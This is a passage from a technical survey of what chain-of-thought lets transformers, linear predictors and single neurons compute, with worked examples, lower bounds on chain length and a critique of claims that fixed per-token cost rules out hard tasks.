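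If the head has visited a cell more than once, several earlier steps have a score of 1, and averaging would mix their symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore subtract a small penalty that is lower for later positions. They build it from differences between 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3), so that it also shrinks like 1/i⁴. The penalty is too small to let a wrong cell outscore the right one, but it gives the most recent visit to the right cell the highest score.

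The construction departs from standard transformers in two other ways. The current position must not attend to itself, since it would always be the most recent match for its own cell. The network must also be able to apply layer normalization to a selected part of a vector, while standard transformers apply it to the whole vector. In return, the proof works even without position labels, whereas Pérez and colleagues needed growing ones.

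The number of bits still has to grow with the length of the text. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with a fixed number of bits is not Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length, but becomes Turing complete when given an external memory. *Position* (2026) argues that a series of models whose precision or context window grows with the input should not count as one universal machine.

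### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues simulated circuits instead of Turing machines. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, where T is any polynomial in n. Each number needs only a constant number of bits, but the length of the vectors grows with log n.

For example, a circuit might compute "x₂ AND NOT x₁" from two input bits. Its first gate reverses x₁, and its second takes the AND of the result and x₂. The vector for each position contains the type of the next gate and the addresses of its inputs. After reading the input 01, the network is at position 2, whose vector specifies a NOT gate with input 1. Attention fetches the first bit, 0, and the feed-forward part reverses it, so the network writes a 1 at position 3. The vector there specifies an AND gate with inputs 2 and 3. Both are 1, so the network writes another 1, which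 is the answer.

Because each gate's value becomes an ordinary input token, the next gate can use it in the first layer. A chain of 1,000 gates, each depending on the one before, needs 1,000 tokens but no additional layers. The addresses fit into the vectors because about log n numbers, even with only a few bits each, can identify any one of polynomially many gates.

At constant precision, the gain is proven without any conjecture. A single pass cannot compute parity, but n intermediate tokens are enough for parity and every other task a finite automaton can do.

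Unlike the Turing machine simulation, this construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position vectors, so it needs a different network for each input length. With polynomially many tokens, these networks can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits. This class, P/poly, contains all of P and some undecidable problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is better suited to claims about what one program can do on inputs of every length.

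The content of the intermediate tokens matters. In an earlier experiment, a language model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain this result. A row of dots adds positions, as padding does, but carries no results from one pass to the next.

They also trained small transformers on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 7, combining rearrangements of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime, and evaluating circuits. Some networks learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. Others received the same results as training targets but could not read them as input, which controlled for the extra information that a chain of thought gives a network to learn from. On the last three tasks, which probably cannot be done in parallel, the networks that could read their intermediate results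 did better, especially when they had few layers. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on the five-object task was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five answers.

### Does a fixed cost per token rule out hard tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models cannot carry out tasks above a fairly low level of complexity. They estimate that a model whose vectors have d entries performs about N²d operations on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of the prompt's content. When they measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 17-token prompts, it always used 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or algebra. They conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that requires more operations than the model performs.

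According to their theorem, a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response to any prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which states that a computer given enough additional time can solve problems it could not solve before. Landymore reported in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper received little attention until WIRED featured it.

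The basic idea is correct for a single token. The TC0 bound is even stricter, since it probably excludes tracking five objects, a task that takes only linear time. But the time hierarchy theorem applies to the model's total work, which grows with every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for any problem a Turing machine can solve in n³ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about n³ tokens. This contradicts the claim that the model must fail, although it does not guarantee that training will find such a transformer.

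Several of the examples fail for simpler reasons:

- **Matrix multiplication.** The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, that is 400 million, compared with one million multiplications. The task fits into the budget that supposedly rules it out.
- **Listing strings.** A list of all strings of length k over n symbols has nᵏ entries, so writing it takes any computer at least that long. Sikka and Sikka say that a model also cannot find the number of such strings. But this number is simply nᵏ, and nobody has to list the strings to calculate it.
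- **Checking another agent's work.** They argue that checking an answer generally takes as long as finding it. To check a claimed product C of matrices A and B, however, one can multiply both AB and C by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. Computing A(Bv) and Cv takes about 3n² multiplications, and each test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Twenty tests miss it less than once in a million.

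Their example of the shortest round trip through 20 cities is harder. Comparing a proposed route with every alternative means checking about 60 quadrillion routes. But that number comes from the brute-force method, and an ordinary computer using the same method would have to check just as many.

Sikka and Sikka also ask whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which write many tokens before they answer, overcome the limit. They write "we don't believe they do", but present this as an intuition that needs more rigorous analysis. Their first reason is that the basic operation still does the same amount of computation, so a single step may still be too complex for it. Their second is that models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks require.

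The simulation answers the objection about single steps by dividing any computation into steps that a fixed number of layers can do. Each step, however late it comes in the computation, consists of finding the head, looking up a symbol and applying a rule.

The objection about the number of tokens still holds. A transformer that writes t tokens cannot solve a problem that takes a Turing machine much more than (n + t)² steps. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a problem that needs n³ steps therefore takes at least n^1.5 tokens, and the simulation uses n³. For n = 100, the lower bound is 1,000 tokens and the simulation uses a million.

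Sikka and Sikka mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for k disks has 2ᵏ − 1 moves. At one token per move, 100,000 tokens are enough for 16 disks, which take 65,535 moves, but not for 17, which take 131,071. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that the computation also grows faster than the number of tokens, because each new token attends to all earlier ones. A chain of a million tokens requires about a million times as many comparisons as a chain of a thousand.

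A fixed amount of computation per token therefore limits what a model can do with a fixed number of tokens, but it sets no fixed limit on how complex a task the model can do if it can keep writing.

### Problems that no computer can solve

Some problems remain unsolvable even with unlimited tokens. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A transformer with computable parameters cannot do this either, because an ordinary computer can run the transformer. Since ordinary computers have the same limit, it does not show that next-token predictors are weaker than other computers.

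The ability to simulate every Turing machine limits what anyone can predict about a transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that this ability requires a model that stops when it writes a special token, because nobody can set the number of steps in advance. No program can decide, for every such transformer and prompt, whether the special token will ever appear, because that program could also decide whether any Turing machine stops, which is impossible. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, one can find out whether the model stops by running it to the limit.

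## How simple can the predictor be and still compute anything?

The transformers in the last section use attention to find the right symbol among thousands of tokens. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that a linear predictor, without attention or stacked layers, can carry out any efficient computation if it can write intermediate tokens. A linear predictor only multiplies the earlier tokens by weights and adds up the results.

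### One gate for each token

Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1. A linear predictor gives each of them a score, which is a weighted sum of the bits so far plus a constant, and writes the token with the higher score. So it writes 1 when the score for 1 minus the score for 0 is at least zero. This difference is also a weighted sum, so each step does the work of one threshold gate, a gate that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold. (In the threshold gates of the earlier sections, every weight was 1.)

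One such gate cannot compute XOR, the parity of two bits. The gate outputs 1 on the inputs 10 and 01 only if each of its two weights reaches the threshold, and it outputs 0 on 00 only if the threshold is above zero. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the gate outputs 1 on 11, where XOR is 0.

The predictor can solve the problem by writing one intermediate token. It first writes g, which is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Then it writes 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2g is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

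| Input | x₁ + x₂ | First token (g) | x₁ + x₂ − 2g | Second token (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This works because the predictor has to choose the top token, which turns the score into a 0 or a 1. This choice is the only non-linear operation in the system. If the predictor passed on the raw score x₁ + x₂ − 2 instead of g, the second sum would be x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 2) = 4 − x₁ − x₂. That is still a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the two steps together could compute no more than one gate.

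Malach's theorem extends the example to circuits of any size. If a threshold circuit with T gates computes a function, a linear predictor can compute it by writing T tokens. Each token is the value of one gate, as in Li and colleagues' circuit simulation, so the circuit can have any depth.

AND, OR and NOT are all threshold gates. For example, x AND y is 1 when x + y is at least 2, and x OR y is 1 when x + y is at least 1. The theorem therefore covers ordinary circuits, which are built from these gates. For inputs of a given length, a circuit can simulate a Turing machine using a number of gates polynomial in the machine's running time. So linear predictors can use polynomially many tokens to compute any efficiently computable function.

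### What the training data must contain

Malach also proved that linear predictors can learn these computations from the right data. The method trains a separate linear classifier for each output position. Every training text gives each classifier one example, which pairs the correct text up to its position with the next token. Efficient algorithms for fitting linear classifiers have existed for decades.

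If each of the T classifiers errs on at most a fraction ε/T of the texts, at most a fraction ε of the texts contain any error. On the rest, the predictor still gets the final answer right when it generates the chain itself. Malach proves the same for any class of predictors that an algorithm can learn from complete chains.

Together, the two results give the universality claim. For any function that a Turing machine computes in T(n) steps, and any distribution of inputs of length n, there is a dataset of texts such that training a linear predictor on it efficiently produces a good approximation of the function. Each text has length polynomial in T(n).

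The theorem establishes only that a suitable dataset exists. In the proof, that dataset comes from a linear predictor that already simulates the target machine. For XOR, the text for the input 11 would be 1110, where the third bit is the intermediate value g and the fourth is the answer. Without g, the text would be 110, and no linear classifier can fit the answers to all four inputs from the input bits alone.

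Malach acknowledges this, writing that the complexity of learning "did not magically 'disappear'" and that the necessary data may be costly or impossible to get. The difficulty is now obtaining a record of the procedure's steps rather than finding the procedure. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity and counts it as a resource that learning requires, alongside examples and computing time.

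Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, reach an equivalent result in another way. They prove that every efficiently computable function breaks down into polynomially many functions that each depend on only a few variables. A learner can learn the whole function if it has a training set for each of these simpler functions.

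Malach also concludes that if some computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), then in theory training a simple next-token predictor on suitable data could achieve it too. This follows from the theorem, but the dataset in the proof comes from running the program, so anyone who could produce it that way would already have AGI. The theorem leaves open whether existing text, such as human writing, records enough of the steps.

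### Stories and multiplication without attention

Malach tested simple predictors on two tasks. The first was to continue stories from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic short stories in words a small child would know. A linear model with 162 million parameters learned to do this from the last 64 tokens. GPT-4 graded continuations from this model and from two small transformers on a scale of 1 to 10.

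| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 162 million parameters | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Transformer, 1 million | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Transformer, 33 million | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

The linear model produced passable text, but its sentences, though grammatical, often did not quite make sense together. In one story, Alice is tired and decides to take a nap, then puts a blanket on the ground and starts to cry. The model came close to the smaller transformer's performance, but used 162 times as many parameters.

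The second task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Malach used a network with 775 million parameters and no attention, which had two non-linear layers between its input and output layers. The training data spelled out the whole calculation. For 1394 × 8618, the text first splits both numbers into digits:

(4×1 + 9×10 + 3×100 + 1×1000) × (8×1 + 1×10 + 6×100 + 8×1000)

It then lists all sixteen products of a digit from the first number and a digit from the second, each with its power of ten. Next it writes their values, starting with 32, 040, 2400 and 32000, and finally the total, 12013492. A pair of digits such as 4×8 is a single token, so the network can learn its product as one fact. Extra zeros pad all the texts to the same length, so each part of the calculation always appears in the same place.

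The network trained for 17 hours on one graphics processor, using three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. On 1,000 of the remaining pairs, it got 96.9% of the answers exactly right. Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters trained for arithmetic, also scored 96.9%. GPT-3.5 scored 1.2% and GPT-4 scored 5.3%.

The GPT figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2023 they did not compare architectures, because the GPT models in Malach's sample answered directly while the small network wrote out a calculation it had practised millions of times. Working through the steps still helps newer models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did poorly on multiplication unless they could write many reasoning tokens, and that they used 5,000 to 30,000 on a single calculation. By July 2026, according to *Not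 All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models could solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but frontier models still could not solve five-digit ones that way.

Malach also trained a transformer with 70 million parameters on the same worked calculations. It got 72% of the individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for the network without attention. The transformer was less than a tenth of the size, so this does not show that attention is a handicap, and Malach thinks a larger one might do well with far more computing power. The fixed layout of the calculations probably also favoured the network without attention, which has separate weights for each position.

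### The same rule at every step

Malach's theorem also relies on separate weights for each step. In the XOR example, the first step uses the weights 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2, and the second uses 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 1. A real language model applies the same parameters at every step. Joshi and colleagues call the use of separate weights the "major deficiency" of Malach's approach. It makes the predictor the circuit itself, written out one gate at a time. A chain of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 sets of weights, with none for token 1,001. The number of training examples also has to grow with the length of the chain.

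A simple rule can work at every step if the information it needs is always the same distance back, as it is for the running parity. On 1101=, the next input bit is always four tokens before the last token, because the text grows by one token each time the rule moves to the next bit.

*On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (Gan, Poggio and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about particular tokens, and each series of answers leads to a leaf that gives the output. A tree that outputs the parity of n bits in one step needs 2ⁿ leaves, because it must check every bit before it can answer. A tree that writes the running parity checks only two tokens at each step, so a few leaves are enough for any n.

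To simulate a Turing machine, their tree writes out the whole tape again after each step of the machine, with the state just before the cell under the head. For the machine in the last section that compares the numbers of a's and b's, the first copies would be:

| Machine steps completed | Text for the tape |
|---|---|
| 0 | [find a] a b |
| 1 | x [find b] b |
| 2 | [return] x y |

Each new token depends only on a few tokens around the same place in the previous copy, so the tree does not have to grow with the tape or the running time. However, the text is much longer. Simulating a machine that takes 1,000 steps on a 1,000-cell tape requires about a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs only about 1,000, because attention can find the latest change to a cell wherever it is in the text. Each tree also works for only one tape length, because the distance to the previous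 copy depends on the length of the tape.

Gan and colleagues also trained ensembles of trees on TinyStories. GPT-4 gave the trees, which had about 300,000 nodes in total, better grades than the transformer with 1 million parameters. But it gave that transformer 4.42 for grammar in this test and 6.9 in Malach's, so grades from the two tests are not comparable. The trained trees also worked on averages of word vectors, unlike the single tree in the theorems.

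Joshi and colleagues designed a class of predictors that use one rule at every step and don't have to copy the tape. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, each token records one step of the machine. The predictors all find the current symbol the same way, by adding up the head's moves, and differ only in their rule tables. For a machine with S states that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, the table has 3S entries, however long the machine runs. The same predictor works for inputs of every length.

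These predictors are easy to learn from complete chains. The learner can use the shared procedure to find which table entry produced each token, so it only has to fill in the table. But the procedure is more complicated than a weighted sum, because it has to add up the moves and find the latest symbol. Both steps are natural uses of attention, so Joshi and colleagues arrived at something like a transformer by asking what a universal predictor needs.

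The predictor can be much simpler if the text grows in a different way. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) let the model read from the front of the text while it appends new symbols to the end. The reading window moves forward one symbol after each step, so the text works like a queue. For example, copying each symbol to the end turns 1101 into 1011 and then 0111, and every symbol eventually returns to the front.

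"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" proves that a fixed table of 2,027 rules is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description of it. Each rule depends on only two neighbouring symbols from an alphabet of 262. The paper also reports a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, apply every rule correctly.

This depends on the unusual way of generating text. In ordinary generation, a deterministic predictor that sees only the last two symbols, with an alphabet of 262, must start repeating within 262², or 68,644, steps. The scheme must also let some rules add two symbols at once. If each rule added only one, the queue could never grow, and the length of the input would limit the machine's memory.

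### A single neuron

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether a linear predictor could simulate circuits in ordinary generation with the same weights at every step. They found a construction that does, but for a circuit with s gates, L layers and n inputs it takes up to (s + 2)^L (n + 1) tokens. For 100 gates in ten layers and ten inputs, that limit is more than 10²¹ tokens. They left open whether fewer tokens would suffice.

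*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, October 2026) solved this problem with a predictor that is a single artificial neuron. The neuron computes one weighted sum of the tokens and writes 1 if the sum is at least zero. The first weight multiplies the last token, the second multiplies the token before it, and so on.

XOR again shows how this can work. Write the input as 1 0 x₁ x₂ 0, and let the weights be −2, 1, 1, 1, −2 and −1, counting back from the last token. For the input 11, the neuron does the following:

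| Step | Text before the step | Weighted sum | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 101101 | −2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The 1 at the start of the text acts as a clock. At the first step, the neuron multiplies it by −2, which sets the threshold to 2. At the second step, the 1 is one place further from the end, so the neuron multiplies it by −1, which sets the threshold to 1. The neuron therefore applies two different thresholds without changing its weights.

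In larger circuits, two connections that need different weights might span the same distance. If the neuron writes the values of three gates at steps 1, 2 and 3, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both span one token, so they must have the same weight. With four gates, writing the values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoids the problem, because the six distances between these steps are all different.

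Mathematicians call a set of numbers with this property a Sidon set. Magen and colleagues use a construction that Paul Erdős and Pál Turán published in 1941, in which the largest number grows only with the square of the number of gates. At the unused steps, a large negative weight on the clock makes the neuron write 0, which has no effect on later sums. Zeros also separate the input bits, so that each connection from an input to a gate spans a different distance.

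The theorem uses a map φ, fixed for each n and s, that turns n input bits x into a longer prompt φ(x). For every threshold circuit C with n inputs and s gates, there is a single neuron that, starting from φ(x), outputs C(x) as its T-th token for every input x. The prompt and the list of weights both have length O(ns + s²), and T is O(s²), where O(...) means at most a constant times the expression in brackets. These bounds do not depend on the circuit's depth. None of the computation happens in φ, because it only copies the input bits and adds zeros and a single 1.

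For a Turing machine that takes τ steps, where τ is polynomial in n, the neuron needs about τ² tokens and nτ + τ² weights, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. So 1,000 steps take around a million tokens. A "single neuron" can also have many parameters. For a circuit with n = 100 inputs and s = 1,000 gates, ns + s² is 1.1 million, about as many weights as the circuit itself could have.

The theorem also holds for ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the tokens are real numbers. Magen and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary image network, which classified 72.15% of the test images correctly. Then they recorded the values of all its internal units on 4,000 images and trained the neuron to reproduce these values one after another. The neuron's classifications matched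 the network's on 99.48% of test images, averaged over five runs.

The neuron was given the image network's wiring, including which connections shared a weight, and had to learn only the 243,658 weight values. The experiment also omitted the ReLU operation at the ten output steps and skipped the unused steps to save time. The results support the claim that a computation is easy to learn from complete records of it, but here the neuron had the network's wiring as well as the records.

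A neuron with d weights reads only the last d tokens, so, as Joshi and colleagues point out, it cannot do a computation that needs more than d bits of memory. The theorem therefore provides a different neuron for each input length and circuit, while a single rule table from Joshi and colleagues works for inputs of every length.

The quadratic number of tokens is unavoidable if the neuron writes the value of every gate and uses a separate weight for each connection. In a chain of 1,000 gates, for example, the 999 gaps between consecutive gates must all have different lengths, so even with the shortest possible gaps, the last gate comes at step 499,501. Whether a neuron could use fewer tokens by representing the circuit in another way is an open question.

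## How many steps, and how much memory and precision, does a problem take?

The number of tokens a problem takes depends on what the predictor can do in one step. Malach therefore defines length complexity for a class of functions to compute and a class of predictors. It is the smallest T such that, for every function in the first class, some predictor in the second gives the right answer as its T-th token on every input.

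### Parity in ten tokens

Writing out the running parity of n bits takes n tokens. A linear predictor with separate weights for each step needs only about log n tokens to find the parity, because each step can add up all the bits. It can write the number of ones in binary, starting with the most significant digit, and the last digit is the parity.

| Token | Rule | Five ones | Six ones |
|---|---|---|---|
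| g₄ | 1 if s is at least 4 | 1 | 1 |
| g₂ | 1 if s − 4g₄ is at least 2 | 0 | 1 |
| g₁ | 1 if s − 4g₄ − 2g₂ is at least 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last digit is the parity, because odd numbers end in 1 in binary. With this method, 1,000 bits take ten tokens. To find the parity of a subset of the bits, the predictor gives the other bits zero weight.

Malach also considers predictors that can only output the parity of up to k earlier tokens. These need about n/k tokens to compute the parity of n bits. They combine the bits in groups of k, then combine the results in groups of k, and so on. For 1,000 bits, they need 999 tokens with k = 2 and 111 with k = 10.

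The shorter chain is harder to learn. There are about half a million ways to choose up to two of 1,000 bits, but more than 10²³ ways to choose up to ten. The running time of a large family of learning algorithms, including variants of gradient descent, grows with this number, which is exponential in k. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly, roughly as k log n. Some short chains are easier to learn, though. The linear predictor needs only ten tokens, and each of its steps is easy to learn from complete chains.

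### Proving that no shorter chain works

A minimum length is harder to prove, because the proof has to rule out every shorter chain. One approach uses running time, since a transformer that writes few tokens cannot solve a problem that takes a Turing machine very long. But as Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, hardly anyone has proved that a specific problem in P takes more than linear time, so this approach gives almost no useful minimum lengths for such problems.

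*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers with strict hard attention, where each head copies the value from a single position. For parity, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length n, so writing out the running parity gives the shortest possible chain up to a constant factor.

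This is less obvious than it may look. A head copies only one position at a time, but it compares all positions before it chooses one, so the network doesn't always need about n steps to read n bits. For example, a single head can check whether a string contains a 0 by looking for one, so the network needs no chain, although every bit can matter.

The proof first fixes some of the input bits to values that make each vector in the network depend on at most c of the other bits, where c does not grow with n. Fixing a few more bits then determines the first token of the chain, fixing a few more determines the second, and so on. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. But changing any free bit changes the parity, so the network is wrong on some inputs.

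The theorem does not depend on any unproven conjecture, and it holds for vectors of any width as long as the number of layers and heads does not grow with the input. For any task that a finite automaton can do, strict hard attention either needs no chain or needs one that grows at least in proportion to the input. Tracking five objects requires a growing chain because it includes parity as a special case, in which the same two objects are swapped repeatedly. Amiri and colleagues also prove that multiplication, finding a median and reachability take at least a linear number of tokens, and they give chains that match these lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

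They also trained transformers on the parity of up to 500 bits, with chains that gave only every k-th running parity. The networks succeeded only when k was at most about 3, so they could skip only a few steps at a time.

The theorem does not apply to attention that can average, which lets a log-precision transformer compute parity in one pass.

### How much information can cross a cut

Tomlinson and colleagues limit the flow of information in a model they call a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). They cut the text at some point and restrict what the network can use from the part before the cut. It gets a summary of *a* bits, computed without access to the later part, and up to *b* single tokens that later positions select by attention. They assume that *a* and *b* stay constant as the text grows.

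Parity is easy for a BAPO, because a summary of one bit can hold the parity of the first part. Majority is hard because the summary would have to hold a count. The researchers prove minimum chain lengths for three tasks. Ignoring constant factors, the results are:

| Task | Shortest possible chain | Shortest chain they found |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: are there more ones than zeros among n bits? | n | n log n |
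| Triplet matching: do the last of n numbers and some two earlier ones add up to a multiple of a given number? | n | n |
| Reachability: do m one-way streets lead from one of n points to another? | m | n² |

The proof for majority constructs two inputs that the network cannot tell apart. Suppose a and b are both 1, and three possible beginnings of the text differ only in three bits, which are 111, 011 or 001. A one-bit summary has only two values, so at least two of the beginnings share a summary. Suppose 111 and 011 do. If the text continues with 001, the first input has four ones and two zeros among these six bits, and the second has three of each, so the right answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. Every other pair has a continuation that separates it in the same way.

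The network could still use attention to fetch one of the three bits. To prevent this, the proof places decoy bits at the positions with the highest attention scores. The decoys are the same in all three beginnings, and half of them are ones, so they do not affect the majority. The network now has the same summary, fetched token and continuation for both inputs, so it writes the same first token. The same is true at every later step, so it gives both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

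Attention may select different positions after each new token, so every step of the chain can require more decoys. With a = b = 1, a chain of 100 tokens requires at most 1,200 decoys. Such a network therefore cannot decide majority on all strings of about 1,200 bits by writing 100 tokens. A longer chain can succeed only because the decoys it requires do not fit in a string of that length.

The main weakness is the assumption that a and b are constant. A log-precision transformer can compute majority in one pass by averaging, which summarizes the input in about log n bits. Whether the limit applies to real models therefore depends on how much information they can reliably pass on, which only experiments can determine.

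The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on inputs of up to 101 items, with 500 questions for each task and size. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy quickly fell to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at the largest size, and its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%.

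The models were nearly perfect without reasoning on tasks that are easy for a BAPO, such as finding the largest number in a list. With reasoning, they did not use more tokens on longer lists. Finding the largest number also requires reading the whole list, so input length alone does not explain why token use grew on the three hard tasks.

The models used far more tokens than they needed. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on triplet matching and reachability at size 101 when its built-in reasoning was switched off and it was told to think in exactly 200 words, but not when it was told to use 50 or 100. On the majority task, it often did not count the ones step by step, or gave a wrong total without working through the steps.

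Some tasks that are hard for a BAPO need only short chains. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read. Following ten pointers takes ten tokens, however long the list is.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a chain raises a transformer's accuracy above the best it could reach without one, then the chain must contain a series of tokens in which later ones depend on earlier ones, and this series must get longer as the input does. Even a long chain would therefore not help if a shallow computation could write it all at once.

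### Textbook algorithms

The simulations in the earlier sections follow a Turing machine, which runs most algorithms slowly because it has to move through memory one cell at a time. An ordinary computer can sort n items in about n log n steps, while a Turing machine with one tape needs at least about n²/log n. For a million items, that is roughly 50 billion steps instead of 20 million.

In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) simulate the Word RAM, a computer that can jump to any address in its memory. Each address holds a number, called a word, and reading, writing, adding or comparing words takes one step. For an input of n items and a program that runs for t steps, the word length w is about log(n + t) bits.

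For each instruction, the transformer writes some scratch work and then a list of changes, each with an address and its new value. It later reads an address by using attention to find the most recent change to it. To swap items 3 and 900, for example, the transformer writes two changes, while a Turing machine has to cross 897 cells.

The simulation takes about tw² tokens for t steps on w-bit words, or tw if the program does not multiply or divide. It can hardly take fewer than tw, because writing a w-bit number with a fixed set of tokens takes about w tokens. A million steps on 20-bit words would take about 400 million tokens, or 20 million without multiplication or division. Simulating the same program through a Turing machine can take t² tokens, which is a trillion.

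For reachability, this shortens the chain from about n² tokens to a roughly linear number times a logarithmic factor, because depth-first search takes linear time on a Word RAM and needs no multiplication.

The proof covers three kinds of network. The first has vectors whose width grows with log² n, the second writes vectors instead of tokens in its chain, and the third has an added recurrent layer, which updates a stored state at each position. The proof does not cover a standard transformer of fixed width that writes ordinary tokens.

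### Is a real model only a finite automaton?

In most of these proofs, the context window (the text the network can process at once) or the precision grows with the problem. A deployed model has a fixed window and stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its window holds 100,000 tokens, the window has at most 10^500,000 possible contents, and the contents determine the next token. So the model appears to be only a very large finite automaton.

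Guanyu Cui, Zhewei Wei and Kun He develop this objection in *Position*. They consider a fixed model that replaces the text in its window with a summary whenever the window fills, much as coding agents such as Claude Code do when they compact a conversation. They prove that a Turing machine with constant memory can simulate the whole system, so the system can recognize only patterns that a finite automaton can. It cannot check, for strings of every length, whether two strings are equal or whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct.

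The proof is sound, but the same objection applies to every physical computer. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory also has a finite number of states. People still call it a general-purpose computer because adding memory lets the same processor solve larger problems. A transformer is general-purpose in the same sense if the network itself doesn't have to change when the memory grows.

Cui, Wei and He show that the answer depends on the software that decides which tokens the network reads at each step.

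| What happens to text that does not fit in the window | What a fixed model can compute |
|---|---|
| The model replaces it with a summary | Whatever a finite automaton can |
| It waits in a queue; the model reads from the front and adds one token at the end per step | Whatever a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input |
| The same queue, but the model may add two tokens per step | Whatever a Turing machine can |
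| The model reads and writes an external memory | Whatever a Turing machine can |

The comparison is informative only if this software is simple. Software that could run Python programs, for example, would make the system Turing complete whatever the model did.

### Making an existing model universal by prompting

Schuurmans and colleagues used the queue with two tokens per step with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their 2,027 rules simulate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. They wrote a single system prompt, an instruction that stays the same for every input, and made the model always output its most probable token. They did not change the model's weights.

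With this prompt, the model applied every rule correctly. The universal machine computes only by applying these rules, so the model will carry out computations of any length without error as long as it keeps giving the same responses. An earlier paper by Schuurmans gave a language model an external memory but relied on additional software to interpret the model's output.

The result answers the finite-automaton objection in principle, because the weights, window and precision all stay fixed while the queue grows. But the model acts only as a lookup table with 2,027 rows, while the software around it stores the queue and moves the window. Cui, Wei and He prove that even a transformer with a window of two tokens can express any table that maps each pair of tokens to a single token. Universality by prompting therefore does not indicate how well a model solves problems when a user simply asks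 it to.

### A window as large as the memory

In ordinary generation, the window can do the work of the queue. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, use a network with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits for each, and let only the window grow. They prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)],

where s(n) is at least n. So with a window of about s(n) tokens, such a network can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) memory cells. The chain may be much longer than the window.

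Each time the network writes a token, the oldest one drops out of the window. To simulate a Turing machine, the network stores a tape symbol and the machine's state in each token. It repeatedly copies the oldest token, changing only what the current step requires, so the tape cycles through the window as it does through the queue. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the network by storing the last s(n) tokens and computing the next one from them.

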